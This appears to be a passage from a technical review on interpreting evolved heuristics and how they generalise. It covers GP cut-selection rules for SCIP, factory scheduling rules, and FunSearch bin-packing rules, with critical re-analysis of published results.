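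The 6% improvement over SCIP doesn't have this bias, because Maudet and colleagues measured it on separate test problems after choosing the winners. But it covers only the seven winners, not the other 98 rules. It would be fairer to pick among the fifteen rules using a third set of problems, with the test problems still held back. Even then, if several rules were nearly tied, another set of problems could easily change the winner and, with it, the published interpretation.

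## What can be concluded from many runs together

A preference that most runs share is better evidence about the problem than one found only in the winning formula, because a chance result of one random start is unlikely to recur in the others. Kommenda, Kronberger and colleagues (2013), in *Data Mining using Unguided Symbolic Regression on a Blast Furnace Dataset*, used GP to predict each of 23 measured quantities from the others. They repeated every search 30 times, because an input can look important in a single run by chance. An input's importance can also change during a run. In one of their runs, two inputs dominated the early formulas, but a third overtook them after 100 generations.

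*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measures how misleading a single model can be. It ranks inputs by importance using the best decision tree, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000, then compares the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). On the "bank" dataset, tau between the rankings from the best tree and from 10,000 trees was −0.22, so more pairs of inputs were in the opposite order than in the same one. Between the rankings from 100 trees and from 10,000, tau was 0.64. This shows that the ranking becomes steadier with more trees, but it doesn't show that the ranking becomes correct.

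### Presence, direction and agreement

Three simple summaries describe a collection of rules:

- **Presence** is the share of rules that contain a given input.
- **Direction** is the number of rules in which raising an input raises the score, and the number in which it lowers the score.
- **Agreement** is the share of situations in which two rules make the same decision.

Suppose three runs return these invented rules for choosing cuts, where the highest score wins.

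- Rule A: eff / N_nonz
- Rule B: dcd / N_nonz
- Rule C: dcd × N_nonz

| Input | Presence | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| eff | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| dcd | 2 of 3 | 2 | 0 |
| N_nonz | 3 of 3 | 1 | 2 |

N_nonz has the highest presence, but it is the only input whose direction differs between the rules. We can measure agreement by applying each rule to a choice between two cuts, P and Q, in four rounds. The numbers in the cut columns are eff, dcd and N_nonz.

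| Round | Cut P | Cut Q | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.5, 4 | 0.6, 0.8, 12 | P | P | Q |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.4, 5 | 0.2, 0.3, 10 | P | P | Q |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.9, 10 | 0.2, 0.2, 5 | P | P | P |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 5 | 0.3, 0.9, 6 | P | Q | Q |

Rules B and C contain the same inputs but agree in only two of the four rounds, which is what coin tosses would give on average. Rules A and B use different distances but agree in three of the four.

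Some researchers count whole formulas instead. *Modeling the Optical Properties of Biological Structures using Symbolic Regression* (2025) repeats a search with different seeds and records how many runs find each formula, and that formula's share of all the acceptable formulas found. This makes sense for a physical law, but for scoring rules it would miss most of the agreement between runs, because equivalent rules can have very different formulas.

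### Measuring agreement

The result of a comparison depends on how the researcher records a decision. Hildebrandt and Branke recorded the chosen job's place in a reference rule's ranking. Tian, Mei and Zhang (2026), in *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Programming with Phenotypic Characterisation in Dynamic Multi-Mode Project Scheduling*, point out that this compares two rules only indirectly. Two rules that pick the jobs ranked first and ninth seem much further apart than two that pick the jobs ranked first and second, although in both cases the rules chose different jobs.

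Tian and colleagues tried three direct records: the raw scores, the full ranking, and a list marking each option as selected (1) or rejected (0). The last guided their search best. They aimed to predict the performance of new rules, but the result also gives some support for comparing rules by their final decisions.

The number of situations used to compare rules also matters. Xu and Neumann acknowledge that a few situations may not separate rules with small differences. That suits them because they want clearly different rules, but it is less suitable for someone trying to interpret the rules. If two rules disagree in 10% of situations, the chance that they agree in all of n randomly sampled situations is 0.9ⁿ, which is 43% for eight situations and about 0.003% for 100.

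Rules from different runs can behave alike even when their formulas have little in common. *Genetic Programming with Model Driven Dimension Repair for Learning Interpretable Appointment Scheduling* (2025) describes rules that set appointment times in 24 simulated clinics, evolved in 30 runs per clinic. Here are two of the best, for clinics that differ only in whether patients also walk in without an appointment. A_i is the appointment time of patient i, counting from zero. M and V are the mean and standard deviation of the consultation time, and CV is V / M. PW is the probability of walk-ins, and CR is a cost ratio, fixed at 0.1.

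- No walk-ins: A_i = (i − CR) × M + (min(0.2 × CR × i², 0.8) − 0.2) × M
- Walk-ins: A_i = (i − 0.31) × M + 0.18 × min(PW × (i − PW − 1) / CV, 1) × i × V

With M = 21 minutes, CV = 0.8, PW = 0.15 in the second clinic, and the first patient at time zero, the rules leave these gaps (in minutes) between successive patients.

| Gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
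| No walk-ins | 15.1 | 22.3 | 23.1 | 23.9 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Walk-ins | 14.4 | 22.0 | 23.2 | 24.3 | 25.5 | 26.6 | 25.7 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

In both schedules, the gaps start short, lengthen towards the middle of the session and then shorten again. Earlier research on optimal appointment schedules found the same "dome" pattern. Counting inputs would not have revealed this similarity, because the two formulas share only i and M.

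### Directions in the cut-selection rules

For each problem class, Maudet and colleagues pooled 75 rules, 15 from each of five versions of their system, which differ in how they decide the number of cuts to add. An appendix lists the five most common inputs in each class. In the table, the first number of each pair is the number of rules in which raising the input raises the score, and the second is the number in which raising it lowers the score. An empty cell means the input is not among the five most common for that class.

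| Problem class | eff | dcd | nvi | obp | N_nonz | M, m, n or d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow | 59–6 | | 5–17 | | | m 4–4, M 8–5, n 8–4 |
| Maximum satisfiability | 29–17 | 13–1 | 43–5 | 11–22 | | m 8–3 |
| Generalised independent set | | | 20–3 | 23–3 | 30–0 | d 12–2, M 6–9 |
| Mixed-integer knapsack | 20–1 | 26–0 | | 15–0 | | m 7–0, M 22–0 |
| Cutting stock | 11–4 | 33–4 | | 17–28 | | d 10–4, M 12–5 |
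| Bin packing | 34–10 | 20–1 | 7–6 | | | d 19–14, M 5–10 |
| Capacitated lot-sizing | 44–1 | 32–0 | 0–12 | 1–3 | 2–3 | |

The clearest pattern is in network flow, where efficacy raises the score in 59 rules and lowers it in 6. (The appendix text gives 60 instead of 59.) For cutting stock, the rules split 17 to 28 on whether objective parallelism raises or lowers the score. A fair coin tossed 45 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in seven, so these rules show no clear common direction. For the independent set problem, the number of nonzero variables, N_nonz, raises the score in 30 rules and never lowers it. N_nonz appears in only five lot-sizing rules and is not among the top five inputs for any other class.

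Twelve of the 35 entries are in the last column, whose inputs have the same value for every cut in a round. The 22 to 0 result for M in the knapsack class, for example, therefore doesn't show a preference for any kind of cut.

Maudet and colleagues don't explain how they classified an input that raises the score at some nodes and lowers it at others. In their best rule for the independent set problem, (d − √eff) / nvi, a higher nvi raises the score at the root and generally lowers it further down the tree. The influence of nvi in this rule could therefore be counted as either positive or negative.

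The number of independent rules in the table is also unclear. Two of the five version names in the appendix don't match those in the main text. According to one passage, one version reuses the main version's scoring rule, but according to another, each version has its own. If 15 of the 75 rules are copies, at most 60 are distinct. The network-flow pattern would hold even if all 15 copies were among the 59, because the split would still be 44 to 6. Removing copies could change a close split, such as 17 to 28, much more. A close split could also arise because the five versions favour different directions.

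The published lot-sizing winner, −N_nonz / (dcd × eff), prefers deep cuts with few variables. The other rules strongly support the preference for depth, but N_nonz appears in only 5 of the 75 rules, and those split 2 to 3 on the direction of the preference. The explicit preference for few variables may therefore be an accident of the winning run.

The independent-set winner doesn't contain N_nonz at all, although this is the most common input in its class. Substituting the definitions of eff and nvi, however, gives

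s = d × abs(β) / v − abs(β) / √(‖α‖ × v)

A larger ‖α‖ shrinks the term that the formula subtracts, so it raises the score at every depth. If all the coefficients are 1, ‖α‖ is the square root of N_nonz. In that case, with the violation v and the right-hand side β fixed, the winning rule ranks cuts with more variables higher, as the 30 other rules do, but counting the rules' inputs would not reveal this.

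### A recurring input in the traveling thief problem

In the traveling thief problem, a thief must visit every city and collect items. A fuller knapsack slows the thief down, and the thief pays rent for each unit of travel time. In *Leveraging Symbolic Regression for Heuristic Design in the Traveling Thief Problem*, Ni and Spector (2024) chose items using a weighted sum based on profit per unit of weight and the distance still to travel. The best weights for this sum varied from problem to problem, so they used GP to evolve formulas that predict those weights, and the share of the knapsack to fill, from facts about each problem.

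They made ten runs for each quantity with each of three kinds of items, and kept up to three formulas from each run. The capacity factor, a number from 1 to 10 that sets the size of the knapsack relative to the total weight of the items, appeared in 90–100% of the formulas in every set, while other inputs usually appeared in fewer than a third. In one version of the packing rule, all the formulas for the share to fill contained the capacity factor, and no other input appeared in more than 13% of them.

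Ni and Spector's conclusion that the other inputs are irrelevant, except perhaps the number of items per city, is too strong. The number of items per city appears in 90% of the formulas in one set, and the rent appears in 93% in another. Each run could also contribute up to three formulas, so 30 formulas do not count as 30 independent results.

After the count, they ran a better test by evolving the formulas again with the capacity factor as the only input. The new curves fitted the best weights well, except for two, which they replaced with straight lines. This is evidence that the capacity factor is enough for a good prediction, which its presence in the formulas could not show on its own.

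### Rebuilding a rule by hand

Kaiser (2024), in *Learning from Evolution*, wrote new rules by hand from what ten evolutionary runs had in common. In the task, 20 simulated robots must agree on whether a floor has more black or white tiles. Each robot sees only the tile below it and hears the opinions of nearby robots. The controllers were small neural networks with a fixed structure, and evolution changed only their weights, so this was not GP.

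Kaiser took the best network from each run and used SHAP to measure how much each input contributed to its decisions. Seven networks relied most on the neighbours' opinions, two on the ground sensor and one on the robot's own previous opinion. The number of messages received was nearly always at its maximum, so that input worked almost like a constant. Of the two networks that performed best on harder floors, one relied most on the neighbours' opinions, and the other, which was slower but more accurate, relied most on the ground sensor.

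The two handwritten rules use only w, the share of neighbours who say white, and g, which is 1 on a white tile and 0 on a black one.

- Weighted rule: choose white if 0.75 × w + 0.25 × g is at least 0.5, and black otherwise.
- Conditional rule: follow the neighbours if at least three quarters of them agree, and otherwise follow the ground sensor. A robot that has heard from nobody keeps its opinion.

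The benchmark also included two standard handwritten rules. In the voter model, a robot copies a random neighbour, and in the majority rule, it adopts the most common opinion around it. On the easiest floors, both rules led to the right answer every time, taking 51–53 seconds on average, compared with about 55 for the typical evolved network. The next table shows the hardest floors, where the two colours were nearly equal. Each cell gives the share of trials in which all the robots agreed on the right colour and the average time to agreement.

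| Mechanism | Mostly black floor | Mostly white floor |
|---|---|---|
| Voter model | 60.2%, 206 s | 60.2%, 206 s |
| Majority rule | 61.1%, 94 s | 61.1%, 94 s |
| Evolved networks (median of ten) | 85.8%, 140 s | 59.2%, 130 s |
| Weighted rule | 69.5%, 110 s | 80.9%, 103 s |
| Conditional rule | 77.4%, 108 s | 75.0%, 109 s |

The handwritten rules were more accurate than both standard rules on these floors, and faster than the evolved networks. Testing such rules checks an interpretation more strongly than counting inputs does, because a rule that used only neighbours and the ground sensor might have performed badly if the networks had depended on something that SHAP missed.

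Good performance still doesn't prove that the handwritten rules work the way the networks do. The rules were somewhat less accurate on mostly black floors and somewhat more accurate on mostly white ones, and Kaiser did not compare their individual decisions with the networks' decisions. She says that the analysis did not reveal the networks' complete strategy, and that she aimed to learn enough to write better rules.

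*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) compares a simplified rule more directly with its original. The original came from FunSearch, an evolutionary system in which a language model writes candidate rules. This rule uses eleven cases to place items of size 20 to 100 into bins of capacity 150. Herrmann and Pallez reduced it to two steps. The simplified rule puts an item in the fullest bin where it would leave less than 7 units free. If there is no such bin, it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. The two versions used the same number of bins on 68.8% of the test problems and differed by fewer than two bins on the rest.

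Herrmann and Pallez could not interpret the code of a second FunSearch rule, so they compared its decisions, item by item, with those of a standard rule that always chooses the emptiest bin. When both rules reused a bin, they usually picked the same one. But the evolved rule often opened a new bin when the standard rule's choice would have left less than about 20 units free. That threshold does not appear in the code, so it could be found only by comparing decisions.

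### Where counts mislead

An input can appear in many good formulas without contributing much to their accuracy. In *Predicting the Energy Output of Wind Farms Based on Weather Data*, Vladislavleva, Friedrich and colleagues (2011) made ten GP runs with 16 inputs and selected 587 good formulas. Six inputs stood out for how often they appeared, among them the month and the humidity. When the researchers measured how much each input contributed to accuracy, only the dew point and two measurements of wind gusts mattered. The two gust measurements were highly correlated, so the researchers kept one and ran GP again with just that and the dew point. The new formulas were about as accurate as the old ones.

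When inputs are correlated, different runs can also choose different ones, which lowers the presence of each. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) gives an example with four genes linked to breast cancer outcomes. The first and third are almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.974, and so are the second and fourth, with 0.994. A model with the first two genes and a model with the last two share no inputs but make nearly the same predictions. If half of the runs choose the first gene and the other half choose the third, each has a presence of only 50%, although every run uses nearly the same information.

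The loss can be severe. When Zhang and colleagues kept only inputs with a stability of at least 0.8 in an artificial dataset, ordinary counting left no inputs and gave a test error of 17.38. Their method, which gives credit for closely related inputs, kept twelve and had an error of 0.32. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proposes the simpler remedy of counting a group of correlated inputs as selected whenever a model contains any of them.

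The cut-selection inputs eff, dcd and nvi all depend on the same violation, so it would be natural to group them. For lot-sizing, 45 rules contain eff and 32 contain dcd. The published table doesn't show how many contain both, so the number that contain at least one could be anywhere from 45 to 75.

Agreement between runs may also come from the search method, which reaches some formulas more easily than others. Averaging over more runs reduces the variation caused by random seeds, but it doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. *Random Symbolic Boosting* (2026) averages the importance of each input over 30 runs and still gets different results from other methods on the same data. On a dataset about yachts, ensembles of decision trees give nearly all the importance to one input, while the paper's method spreads much of it over the others.

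Chance provides a useful baseline for how often an input appears in the rules. If a formula has three input positions and the program fills each at random from ten inputs, a given input appears with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With eight positions, the probability is 57%. Efficacy appears in 65 of the 75 network-flow rules, or 87%, which is well above both, but an input that appears in 50% of the rules could mean very little if the formulas are long. Running the same program with parents chosen at random instead of by fitness would give a better baseline.

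Runs that use the same training problems are all affected by the quirks of those problems. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 random resamples from one dataset of 124 observations and found all the good models for each. The number of good models ranged from ten to over ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of a certain input ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it. Even a complete list of good models for one dataset can therefore mislead. The paper's method combines the importance values from the good models of many resamples and reports the whole distribution.

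### A defensible report

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to interpret evolved rules:

1. Give each run its own seed and its own sample of training problems. Choose the number of runs in advance.
2. Keep every rule within a stated margin of the best on separate problems, not only the winner.
3. Simplify the rules, and leave out inputs that never change a decision.
4. For each input or group of related inputs, report the number of rules in which it raises the score, lowers it, or does both, using real decision situations. Compare its presence with a baseline from random selection.
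5. Let all the rules decide in the same few hundred situations and report how often each pair agrees. If they fall into groups, describe each group separately, because an average of two strategies may describe neither.
6. Write the proposed reading as a simple rule. Measure both its performance and how often it makes the same decisions as the evolved rules, again on new problems.

The number of runs limits how firm the result can be. If 12 of 15 independent runs share a preference, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is about 52% to 96%. If all 15 share it, the lower limit is still only 78%.

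For lot-sizing, the published data cover only part of this procedure. The 75 pooled rules were all trained on the same 50 problems. Efficacy raised the score in 44 rules and lowered it in one, while the directed distance raised it in 32 and lowered it in none. An explicit preference for few variables appeared in at most three rules, including the winner. How often the 75 rules would choose the same cuts is unknown.

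## Whether evolved rules work on new problems

Even if many runs agree, they may agree only about the problems they trained on. Generalisation is how well a rule works on problems unlike those, and it depends on what has changed. A user might apply an evolved rule to:

- larger problems of the same kind, such as a factory with more jobs
- problems whose numbers follow another distribution, such as processing times that are mostly short but occasionally very long
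- another class of problem, such as bin packing instead of network flow

An explanation of a rule can also fail on new problems, even if the rule keeps working. For maximum satisfiability, Maudet and colleagues evolved the cut-selection rule nvi × (dcd − d), where nvi is a cut's normalised violation, dcd its directed cutoff distance and d the depth in the search tree. If two cuts have a dcd of 0.5 and nvi values of 0.4 and 0.8, they score 0.2 and 0.4 at the root, where d = 0, so the cut with the larger violation ranks higher. Three levels down, they score −1 and −2, so the cut with the smaller violation ranks higher. Someone who studied only decisions at the root would get the effect of violation backwards for much of a deep tree. On the harder test problems, SCIP still needed 13% less time with this rule than with its default.

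### Cut selection on harder problems

The table gives average solving times in seconds on the test problems, which take on average 41 times as long to solve as the training problems. HEM is a neural method that learns by trial and error how to rank cuts and how many to add. The solver stopped after 500 seconds, so an average of 500.0 means it solved none of the 50 problems in time.

| Problem class | Evolved rule | SCIP's default | No cuts | HEM | Rule from another class |
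|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow | 23.1 | 25.7 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 |
| Maximum satisfiability | 245.2 | 281.6 | 262.2 | 447.1 | 423.4 |
| Generalised independent set | 306.3 | 334.2 | 71.3 | 204.3 | 269.1 |
| Mixed-integer knapsack | 18.7 | 14.5 | 234.7 | 295.0 | 258.7 |
| Cutting stock | 137.4 | 181.0 | 452.3 | 399.9 | 450.3 |
| Bin packing | 191.4 | 169.1 | 293.2 | 400.2 | 296.6 |
| Capacitated lot-sizing | 172.4 | 147.9 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 |
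| Average | 156.4 | 164.9 | 330.5 | 392.4 | 385.4 |

The evolved rules have the best average, but SCIP's default is faster on knapsack, bin packing and lot-sizing. On the independent set problem, solving without cuts is more than four times as fast as solving with the evolved rule. The evolved system cannot produce a rule that uses no cuts, because it always adds at least the top-ranked cut.

Maudet and colleagues report a 6% improvement over SCIP, but the averages in their table differ by only 5%. Averaging times in seconds also gives most of the weight to the slow classes. If every class counts equally, using the geometric mean of the seven time ratios, the evolved rules are only about 1% faster than SCIP.

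Some of this small advantage may come from the procedure that decides how many cuts to add, rather than from the formulas. A variant with its own evolved rules kept every non-parallel cut, which is close to what SCIP does by default. It averaged 163.1 seconds, only 1% less than SCIP.

The comparison may also be unfair to the evolved rules. The three classes where SCIP does better all come from benchmark libraries, and the researchers do not say which settings they used to check that these problems were solvable within 300 seconds. If they used SCIP's default, they removed problems that are slow under the default but kept problems that are slow only under the evolved rules. The bin packing results are consistent with this, with a standard deviation across problems of 54 seconds for SCIP and 159 seconds for the evolved rule.

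The figure of 41 combines classes that differ widely. Dividing the test times by the average training times gives about 120 for the independent set problem but only 1.1 for knapsack. The evolved rule lost to SCIP on knapsack, where the test problems were hardly harder than the training ones, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the loss. The published tables give SCIP's times only for the test problems, so readers can't tell whether the evolved rules lost an advantage on harder problems or never had one.

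### Rules from the wrong class

For the last column of the table, the program gave each test problem a randomly chosen rule that had evolved for one of the other six classes. The average rose from 156.4 to 385.4 seconds. Maudet and colleagues describe this variant as consistently the worst and conclude that the rules work because they capture features of the class they evolved for.

The table has several exceptions. On the independent set problem, the wrong-class rules beat SCIP, the rule evolved for that problem and every other GP variant in the study. They beat HEM on maximum satisfiability, knapsack and bin packing, and were slightly faster than no cuts on cutting stock. On network flow and lot-sizing, they tied with both at the time limit. They were never alone in last place on any class, and their average was better than HEM's.

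The results are also suspiciously close to those for no cuts. The averages are identical on network flow and lot-sizing, and within about 1% of each other on bin packing and cutting stock. This is hard to explain by poor ranking alone. The network-flow rule ranks most cuts almost exactly by efficacy, much as SCIP's own rule does, and SCIP solves the lot-sizing problems in 148 seconds on average. Yet all 50 lot-sizing problems timed out, and with six rules to draw from, the chance that none of them received the network-flow rule is about 1 in 9,000.

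The borrowed rules may have led the solver to add the wrong number of cuts, or the test may have had a technical fault. One possible fault is in the knapsack rule, exp(dcd × m), where m is the number of constraints. Once dcd × m passes about 709, the result is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. A problem with 10,000 constraints reaches this limit at a dcd of about 0.07. Testing each of the seven rules separately on each problem class would show which ones transfer.

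### Factories of different sizes

Zhu and colleagues tested generalisation more systematically, using scheduling rules for a simulated factory. Jobs arrive in batches, and each job has several operations. As in Xu and Neumann's factory, GP evolves a routing rule and a sequencing rule together. The score is the weighted average lateness, so lower is better.

The basic factory has 10 machines and 5,000 jobs, which arrive in batches of one to nine. Its utilisation, the share of capacity in use, is 0.85. A job is due at its arrival time plus 1.2 times its estimated processing time. In each experiment, Zhu and colleagues changed one feature of this factory, except in one case where they changed machines and jobs together. They evolved rules for each of five versions of the factory and tested them on all five. They ran every search 30 times, with 500 rule pairs over 100 generations, and tested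 the differences for statistical significance at the 5% level.

The next table compares rules trained on the test setting with rules trained on a very different one.

| Test setting | Trained on the same setting | Trained on a different setting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 jobs | 297.6 | 282.7 (10,000 jobs) |
| 10,000 jobs | 371.9 | 412.7 (100 jobs) |
| 2 machines | 638.6 | 1,003.1 (50 machines) |
| 50 machines | 61.0 | 1,036.2 (2 machines) |
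| 20 machines and 10,000 jobs | 246.7 | 633.8 (2 machines and 1,000 jobs) |
| Utilisation 0.95 | 700.0 | 827.5 (utilisation 0.50) |
| Due-date factor 4.0 | 33.1 | 57.0 (factor 1.0) |
| Batches of 30–40 jobs | 2,561.6 | 3,782.0 (single jobs) |
| Uniform distribution | 380.9 | 439.8 (exponential distribution) |

Rules trained with many jobs did better on short simulations than rules trained on them. The number of machines mattered much more. Rules trained with two machines left jobs in a 50-machine factory 17 times as late as rules trained with 50 machines did. Keeping 500 jobs per machine did not solve the problem, although Yi Mei and Mengjie Zhang found in 2016 that a similar ratio of jobs to machines helped in small factories where all jobs were known in advance.

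Zhu and colleagues conclude that rules generalise well only between similar settings, and this holds at the extremes. In their results, though, rules trained at intermediate settings generalised more widely. Rules trained at a utilisation of 0.85 were not significantly worse at any of the other four levels, from 0.50 to 0.99, than rules trained at that level. At 0.75 they even averaged 239.3, compared with 247.8 for the rules trained there. Similarly, rules trained with 10 machines matched those trained with 5 or 20, but not those trained with 2 or 50. Training in the middle of the expected range may therefore be an easy way to get a more general rule.

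Evolved rules did not work well when the shape of the distributions changed between training and testing. Zhu and colleagues drew data such as processing times from five distributions: exponential, gamma, lognormal, normal and uniform. In all 20 combinations where the training and test distributions differed, the rules were significantly worse than rules trained on the test distribution.

One of these results also shows how much the choice of run can matter. Rules trained on the normal distribution averaged 110.3 on the exponential distribution, with a standard deviation of 500.8, while rules trained on the exponential distribution scored 14.8. Twenty-nine runs scoring about 19 and one scoring about 2,760 would produce almost exactly that average and standard deviation. If that happened, most of the rules transferred tolerably and one failed completely, and a user with only one rule would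 not know which kind it was.

### Similar decisions, similar results

Zhu and colleagues explain these results in terms of decision points, the moments when a rule has to choose. They simulated the factories with a fixed pair of handwritten rules and recorded how much work was waiting at a machine each time it became free and a rule had to choose its next operation.

Changing the number of jobs hardly affected the distribution of these workloads. It mainly changed the number of decisions, from 747 in a simulation with 100 jobs to 61,673 in one with 10,000. Training on the long simulation therefore exposes a rule to the same kinds of situation, but many more of them. A long simulation probably also measures fitness more reliably, because a few lucky decisions have less effect on the average. Zhu and colleagues did not separate these two explanations.

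Changing the utilisation affected the workloads. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the distributions overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring settings such as 0.75 and 0.85 overlapped by roughly 0.7 to 0.8, while 0.50 and 0.99 overlapped by only 0.09. Greater overlap was associated with lower lateness, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.91 at the five test levels.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each correlation uses only five points, and only two of the five correlations are significant at the 5% level, one of them barely. Settings with less overlap also differ more in utilisation, so almost any measure of difference would give a similar correlation. The analysis covers only the number of jobs and the utilisation, not the number of machines or the shape of the distributions, where rules generalised worst.

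A change in decision points can also make an explanation wrong. Zhu and colleagues give WIQ + (NIQ × PT) as an example of a routing rule. WIQ is the amount of work waiting at a machine, NIQ is the number of operations waiting there, and PT is the time the new operation would take. The machine with the lowest score gets the operation.

Suppose an operation takes 10 minutes on machine A and 30 on machine B. If both queues are empty, both machines score 0, so processing time has no influence. If each queue holds three operations totalling 60 minutes of work, A scores 60 + 3 × 10 = 90 and B scores 60 + 3 × 30 = 150, so processing time decides the choice. The partial derivative of the score with respect to processing time (PT) is the number of operations in the queue (NIQ), which is 0 in the first case and 3 in the second. Someone who analysed the rule only in a quiet factory, where the queues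 are empty, would wrongly conclude that PT is irrelevant.

### Rules written by a language model

FunSearch, which produced the two bin-packing rules that Herrmann and Pallez analysed, uses a language model instead of crossover and mutation. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The system shows the model two of the better programs found so far, prompts the model to write a new one, and scores the new program on training problems.

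FunSearch evolved rules for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin immediately. The standard handwritten rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch evolved one rule for bins of capacity 150 and item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. It evolved another for bins of capacity 100 and item sizes from a Weibull distribution, in which about four in five items are between 20 and 60. The table shows how many more bins each method used than a theoretical minimum.

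| Test problems | Best fit | FunSearch rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sizes, smallest problems | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform sizes, largest problems | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull sizes, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull sizes, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The uniform rule was trained only on problems of the smallest size, so its growing advantage is good evidence that it generalises to larger problems. But the item sizes in each test followed the same distribution as in training.

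In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested what happens when the distribution changes. They compared five handwritten rules with five written by language models, on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Three of the model-written rules came from FunSearch, and the other two came from the research behind Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), a system that evolves code together with descriptions in words.

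Best fit did best overall, using 5.85% more bins than the theoretical minimum. FunSearch's Weibull rule used 113.21% more than the minimum, so its bins were typically less than half full. It came last on every dataset, including one whose item sizes came from a Weibull distribution with different parameters. On the distribution it was evolved for, with 10,000 items, it used 0.37% more bins than the minimum, compared with 4.00% for best fit.

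FunSearch's uniform rule came second overall. Its code suggests that it did well because it often acts like first fit, a handwritten rule that already works well on many kinds of problem, rather than because it contains a general insight into packing. Unless a very tight fit is available, the rule takes the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. If a bin holds 10,000 units, nearly every placement leaves more than 21, so the rule becomes first fit.

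Sim and colleagues also tuned the numbers in the evolved rules, such as thresholds and powers, which changed the results across the benchmark by between −2.5% and +0.9%. They suggest that no amount of tuning can fix rules this specialised, but they tuned only on the original training distributions. Their experiment therefore shows that the numbers already suited the training problems, but not whether different numbers would make the rules work on new ones.

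Another test used problems evolved so that one rule solved each with fewer bins than any other, with 100 problems for each of nine rules. All the items had sizes from 20 to 100. On the problems they did not win, FunSearch's two uniform rules came within 1% of the winner 28% and 20% of the time, and best fit did so 12% of the time. On the 12 independent datasets, best fit led with 40%, compared with 27% and 30% for the same two FunSearch rules. The FunSearch rules therefore coped well with unusual orders of arrival as long as the item sizes stayed familiar.

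### A simpler rule with the same idea

Romera-Paredes and colleagues observed that several of their rules fill a bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave plenty of room. This avoids leaving gaps too small for later items. Suppose no item is smaller than 20, and an item of size 60 arrives when two bins have 75 and 90 units free. Best fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 15, which no later item can fill. The FunSearch rule puts it in the second and leaves 30, which a small item may still use.

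This explanation of the uniform rule remains correct on other problems, even where the rule works badly. If some items have a size of 5, the rule still avoids a gap of 15, but there is no longer a good reason to do so.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also found that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. For example, one program evolved for a different problem, in combinatorics, treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three. The researchers noticed this symmetry in the code, restricted the search to symmetric solutions and found better ones.

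Herrmann and Pallez apply a stricter standard, under which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. They found the uniform rule relatively easy to understand. The Weibull rule is only a few lines long, but one line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. At that point they stopped trying to understand the code and compared decisions instead, which took scheduling expertise and several rounds of experiments. The two papers can both be right, since a program can be much clearer than a list of numbers and still confuse an expert.

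Herrmann and Pallez then turned the limits of 7 and 21 units in their simplified version of the uniform rule into two adjustable thresholds, a and b. They also let the second step use any standard rule to choose among the roomier bins, such as first fit or worst fit, which picks the emptiest bin.

On the uniform problems, with a = 5, b = 24 and first fit, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins on average than FunSearch's rule and 2.71% fewer than best fit. On the Weibull problems, with a = 1, b = 21 and worst fit, it used 0.12% fewer than FunSearch's rule, 0.15% fewer than EoH's and 3.39% fewer than best fit. It also beat all of them on several other uniform and Weibull distributions. On one of these, FunSearch's Weibull rule did too badly for its results to fit on the graph.

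The comparison on the other distributions is somewhat uneven, because Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for each distribution, while the evolved rules kept their original numbers. They acknowledge that their rule would be just as specialised as the evolved ones if its thresholds were fixed. Their strategy generalises, but the thresholds have to be chosen again for each distribution. The rule's simplicity is still an advantage, because finding new thresholds takes a few minutes on a laptop.

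The strategy also needs enough items, because leaving room in a bin helps only if a suitable item arrives later. With fewer than 90 items, best fit beats FunSearch's uniform rule. In the worst case, where every item is smaller than b, the two-threshold rule can use up to c / (c − b) times as many bins as necessary, where c is the capacity. With c = 150 and b = 24, this is 19% too many. The uniform rule therefore improves with more items and does poorly with fewer, whereas the scheduling rules in Zhu and colleagues' study still worked well when moved from problems with many jobs to problems with few. Decisions in a factory with a steady flow of work stay similar however long it runs, but the value of a gap in a bin depends on how many items are still to come.

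### Evolving for variety

More recent systems try to make generalisation part of the search. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) evolves rules and problems against each other. It looks for problems on which one rule beats another, then uses a language model to write new rules for the types of problem where the current ones perform poorly. Finally, it selects a small set of rules with different strengths.

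MOSAIC's rules for finding short round trips were trained on trips with 50 cities. The best of five rules gave routes 5.0% longer than the optimum with 50 cities and 11.0% longer with 200, where the closest rival's routes were 14.1% longer. MOSAIC's error still more than doubled on the larger problems, and the user has to run all five rules on every problem and keep the shortest route.

On knapsack problems, a team of three MOSAIC rules had less than half the error of a simple handwritten rule at the training size of 100 items (0.119% against 0.259%). With 500 items, the handwritten rule was better (0.135% against 0.177%), and MOSAIC needed five rules to beat it.

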